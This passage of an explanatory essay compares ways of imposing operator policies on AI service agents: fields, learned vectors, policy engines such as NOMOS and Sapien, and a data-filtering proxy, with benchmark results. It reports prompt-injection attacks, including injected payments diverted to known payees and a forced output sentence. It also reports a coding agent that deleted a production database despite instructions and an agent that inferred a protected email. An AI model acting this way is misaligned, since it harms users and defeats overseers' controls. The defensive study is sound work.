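This deals with the lost jacket. But suppose another customer is waiting for a dress to wear to a wedding on Saturday and asks whether to buy another one. The courier's page lists the parcel as delayed, and the depot is closed until Monday. The field lets the agent reply that the dress is slightly delayed, which is true but could persuade the customer to wait for a dress that will arrive too late.

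The written rule had an open-ended exception, which the engineer replaced with the one case that had already come up. The rule's purpose was to keep customers from forming false beliefs. A capable model can apply that purpose to statements about stock or customs checks, but `mention_delay` covers only delays. The rule also let the agent judge what each customer would conclude, while the field fixes that judgement in advance for everyone.

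*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) describes a similar loss in τ²-bench, a newer version of the τ-bench customer service test. Its airline policy includes the rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it." Software could enforce a stricter version that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The tools would then stay blocked for a passenger who wrote "I want you to pay for my hotel", even though that is an explicit request.

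### How many policies a set of fields can express

A format can tell apart only as many policies as it has settings. *K* yes-or-no fields have 2ᴷ settings, and MANCELLE-3B's 844 three-valued features have 3⁸⁴⁴. Measured in bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice, this is:

log₂(3⁸⁴⁴) = 844 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,338 bits

The realistic number of settings is lower, about 2⁵¹⁹, because training never switched on more than 48 features at once or marked more than 48 as absent. That is still far more than any shop needs.

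Having many possible settings doesn't help if no field expresses the rule. Switching the third rule on or off takes only one bit, but that bit has to represent the rule, and a channel whose features describe topics and style may have no suitable feature. The operator could assign the rule to an unused setting, but nothing would make the model follow it until someone trained the model to respond to that setting.

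Counting is just as uninformative for text. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 can carry about 340 bits, but nearly all 20-token strings are gibberish. A sentence can express the third rule because the model learned what "mislead" and "delay" mean in pretraining.

### How much a learned vector can hold

Learned vectors can hold a lot of information. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one trainable vector in front of a frozen model's input and adjusted it until the model reproduced a chosen text. They also measured the information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduced uncertainty about the text.

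From one vector, Llama 3.1 8B could almost perfectly reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The limit for random words was 792 tokens, but the information gain was similar, at about 4,500 bits compared with 4,900 for the books. The limit therefore seems to depend more on how unpredictable a text is than on its length. At 16 bits per number, the vector could in theory store 65,536 bits, so the model used about 7% of its capacity. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and a smaller Llama model reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. If capacity grew in proportion for the larger model too, a company policy of 50,000 tokens would fit in about 32 vectors.

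But a model that can recite a policy from a vector may not follow it. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, compared two ways of compressing a system prompt into one learned token. The first trained the token only to make the model reproduce the prompt. The second also trained it to make the model respond as it would with the full prompt:

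*L* = 0.1 × *L*(reproduce the prompt) + 0.9 × *L*(match the responses)

The table gives win rates for playing a character, as judged by GPT-4o, and the percentage of arithmetic problems solved.

| Input | Qwen3-4B, character | Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, character | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 38.8 | 70.0 | 60.4 | 73.7 |
| Full system prompt | 94.5 | 82.4 | 69.3 | 82.0 |
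| Token trained to reproduce it | 52.2 | 64.2 | 21.4 | 2.5 |
| Token trained on both goals | 92.9 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 81.7 |

With the first kind of token, Llama did far worse than with no prompt. The second kind kept an average of 98.9% of the full prompt's performance across four models. That figure overstates how much of the prompt's effect the token kept, because even without a prompt, Llama reached 87% of its full-prompt score for playing a character. The prompt added 8.9 points to Llama's score, and the token kept 5.8 of them, or about 65%. On Qwen, where the prompt made much more difference, the token kept 97% of the gain.

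One vector can therefore reproduce most of a long prompt's usual effect. But the scores are averages, so the vector could lose an exception that matters in one conversation out of a thousand without noticeably changing them.

### Turning a coach's instructions into numbers

An operator can also write sentences and have software convert them into settings. Sun, Shen and colleagues built such a system for simulated five-a-side football (*Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, AAAI 2026). The network that controls the players receives ten style parameters for preferences such as passing, shooting and holding the ball. Before each training match, software drew a set of values for these parameters, which changed the rewards for the matching behaviours.

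The network learned many styles this way without anyone having to write a test for whether a team had "parked the bus" (defended with nearly every player). This is an advantage of the structured input, because it is hard to score how well an agent follows an abstract instruction.

A separate interpreter converts the coach's instruction. A small language model encodes the instruction and a description of each behaviour. The instruction yields a first estimate *Yᵢ* for each parameter, and the description yields a scale *γᵢ* and an offset *βᵢ*:

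parameter *i* = *γᵢ* × *Yᵢ* + *βᵢ*

The researchers trained the interpreter on 80% of about 8,600 labelled instructions and tested it on the rest. Its mean absolute error was 0.671, compared with 0.751 to 0.992 for three earlier designs. The parameters run from 0 to 1, so 0.671 is very unlikely to be the typical error for a single parameter, and the figures are useful mainly for ranking the designs. In matches, teams told to play tiki-taka, a short-passing style, made the most passes, and teams told to "park the bus" drew a very high share of their games.

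Some errors arise before interpretation because the instruction has no matching parameter, as when a coach wants the team to go easy on an injured opponent. The interpreter can also choose the wrong values, as MANCELLE-3B's did when it missed the "not" in a prohibition. The same instruction could produce somewhat different teams depending on the interpreter. When general chatbots replaced the football interpreter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's settings made one attacking tactic more cautious, and Llama 3.1 8B's led to more passing in tiki-taka. The players' response to the numbers looks more dependable, because raising any of the four tested parameters changed the matching statistic smoothly.

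Sun and colleagues did not test attacks. In the shop's case, customers could influence the settings if the interpreter read their messages, as users can with the most accurate version of HyperSteer. They could not do so if the interpreter converted the manager's policy once, before any customer arrived.

### Letting software apply the rule

Once a rule has an exact meaning, ordinary software can apply it, and using a language model instead only adds a chance of error. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-bench runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Newer models may lower that share further, but a company whose agent makes irreversible payments wants to know whether a forbidden payment can happen at all, which can't be determined from a lower average.

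Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a policy engine that checks every tool call. Each of its rules lists the tools it guards, a condition that software can evaluate, and the sentence it came from. The shop's refund limit might become:

```
type:       precondition
tools:      pay_refund
condition:  at_most_200_or_approved
sentence:   "Refund at most $200 without staff approval."
```

When the agent proposes a tool call, the engine works as follows:

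1. It finds the rules that guard that tool.
2. It evaluates their conditions using the call's arguments and a store of facts. The facts come only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent cannot create an approval by claiming to have one.
3. A precondition blocks the call until its condition is true. A second type of rule, a prohibition, blocks the call while its condition is true.
4. If a rule blocks the call, the tool doesn't run. The agent receives an error that includes the rule's sentence, and can try something else.

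The check takes microseconds and uses no language model. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition lets it through, so preconditions are safer for approvals.

Yu and colleagues tested the engine with gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. In the first two rows, "failures" are actions that changed a record and broke the policy. In the other rows, they are successful prompt injections on AgentDojo. The last two columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

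| Test | Failures without engine | Failures with engine | Tasks without engine | Tasks with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail service | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

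The airline agent completed more tasks with the engine because a forbidden change to a booking usually ruined the task anyway. It also changed 116 records instead of 353. In team chat, the engine was nearly unusable. Its rules allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and links that the user had named, but legitimate requests often require following a link found in a message.

The zero for banking also needs a qualification, because in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent diverted an injected payment to someone already in the account's history. The engine allowed these payments because the policy did.

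### Controlling what the agent receives

A policy engine can also filter what tools return. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) put a proxy between the agent and a company's databases. The proxy can refuse a request, narrow it or hold it for approval, and can remove records and fields from the reply before the model receives them. The data owner sets the maximum access, and a second policy for a particular agent can reduce that access but not extend it.

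The evaluation covered 3,621 trials across several configurations and four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent made a forbidden change. With written rules alone, 57.6% of trials failed. Adding the proxy reduced this to 0.2%, but the share of requests fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that drop was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the proxy was supposed to deny or hold. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the requests that the proxy was supposed to grant after trimming the data.

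### A new policy for every request

A personal assistant has no fixed list of duties, so its engine needs a policy for each request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google, has a language model write that policy before the agent starts. The policy describes the permitted order of tool calls and can refer to earlier results. If a user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then pay only a sender on that list, and only an amount from it.

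The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and asked whether the policy still allowed the attacker's goal. Across four models, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On longer tasks from another benchmark, Toolathlon, it ruled out 62–85%, compared with 22–35%. With a policy, the agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without one. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury". Writing the policy also took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo.

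Sapien's policy writer also interprets text, so it could reintroduce the risk of injection. Normally it reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation. But if the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has delegated those decisions to the list, as if its text were part of the request.

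This reasoning doesn't work for the refund desk, where the user is a customer. Sapien does not check whether a request is proper, so a customer who asked for $300 could get a policy that permits a $300 refund. The shop has to derive its limits from its own policy. It could still add a policy for each request, as long as that policy can only narrow those limits, as in Millstone and colleagues' design.

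### How much of a policy compiles

Hong and colleagues examined how many written rules software could enforce. They sorted the rules of three specialised agents by hand, leaving out sentences that only gave information or that the agent could not fulfil through its behaviour.

| Agent | Rules software could enforce | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
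| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's arguments or requiring a confirmation. When these rules were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20–78% of tasks. Enforcing them in software removed a large class of violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

The 74% may not apply to agents in general, because language models wrote the medical policy and all three agents have narrow jobs. In a wider review of 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, Hong and colleagues found that 85% did not state rules precisely enough to verify. Many gave no rules, or gave only goals such as refusing anything unsafe.

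Software could not enforce four kinds of rules. Some concerned tone or manner, and others banned unsupported statements. A third kind set the order of a conversation, such as asking for a passenger's details before the trip details. The rest required common sense, like the rule about explicit requests for compensation. The shop's third rule also requires common sense.

Even an enforceable rule can be translated into code incorrectly. For NOMOS, a language model proposed rules from each policy five times, and software checked the proposals for structural defects, then merged them by majority vote. In the airline policy, 29 of 79 proposals were defective, and in the retail policy, 7 of 53 were. One retail proposal blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5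 retail rules could not work.

Structural checks cannot detect a rule that runs but means the wrong thing. One telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

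The researchers found another error only by examining individual refusals. The airline's policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights, but another clause lets those passengers change cabin. The compiled rule blocked cabin changes too, as did the reference rule the researchers had written by hand. The exception was lost when each sentence became a separate rule.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that tries to catch both sorts of error when it translates instructions into Cedar, a formal policy language. A strict check looks for invalid syntax and contradictions, and a softer one compares the result with the spirit of the original. The system revises its rules after each round of checks. The softer check still requires interpreting text, but engineers can run it before the agent serves customers.

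### Rules about what the agent says

The shop's third rule concerns something the agent says, but policy engines govern actions. NOMOS does not cover what an agent says, and Sapien cannot block a sentence in a final reply either. One AgentDojo attack only asks the agent to output a particular sentence, and it accounted for 36% of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out.

In Millstone and colleagues' trials, adding written rules to the prompt cut the share of answers that contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. The code-based proxy kept the data from the model, yet in 4 of 1,065 trials the agent still revealed a protected email address, which it had worked out from a person's name and the usual format of the company's addresses.

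Software can control a reply completely if it also writes the reply. Hong and colleagues suggest fixed templates for this, such as a standard summary after a cancellation. The shop could use a template to confirm refunds, but it could hardly prepare one for every question about a late parcel.

Sapien sends such questions back to a language model. If a user asks the agent to send Alice a summary of some notes, code fixes the recipient, and a second model judges whether the draft summarizes the notes faithfully. The second model receives much less text than the agent does, and an attacker who fools it still can't change the recipient. But 82% of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out on AgentDojo, and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on meaning that fixed checks cannot assess.

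The shop could use the same arrangement by making the agent send its replies through a tool. A second model would compare each draft with the shop's records and decide whether it would mislead the customer. This check may well catch mistakes, but the third rule would still be an English sentence that a language model has to interpret.

### Code, fields or text

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) sorts policies by whether their definition is strict or fuzzy and whether their enforcement is hard or soft. Hard enforcement is deterministic, while soft enforcement relies on a model and offers no guarantee. The paper's example of a bad match is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear written instructions not to change anything. Access controls could have prevented the deletion. A rule against flattering users, by contrast, is fuzzy, and soft enforcement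 is the best currently available.

For the shop, the choice might look like this:

| Rule | Best form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at most $200 without approval, and only to the charged card | Code | The payment call contains the amount and the card |
| Keep other customers' records private | Code | Software can remove them before the model receives them |
| Be fairly formal and brief | Field or text | These are matters of degree, and an occasional lapse does little harm |
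| Ask for the order number before discussing the problem | Text, or separate stages in code | Code can enforce the order only if the shop splits the conversation into stages |
| Do not mislead customers about delays | Text, perhaps with a second model as a check | The answer depends on what this customer will conclude |

A field given to the model suits settings such as formality, where the football system's sliding scales would be useful.

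A rule in code can also stay in the prompt. If the prompt didn't state the $200 limit, the agent would learn of it only when a payment failed, perhaps after promising a customer $300.
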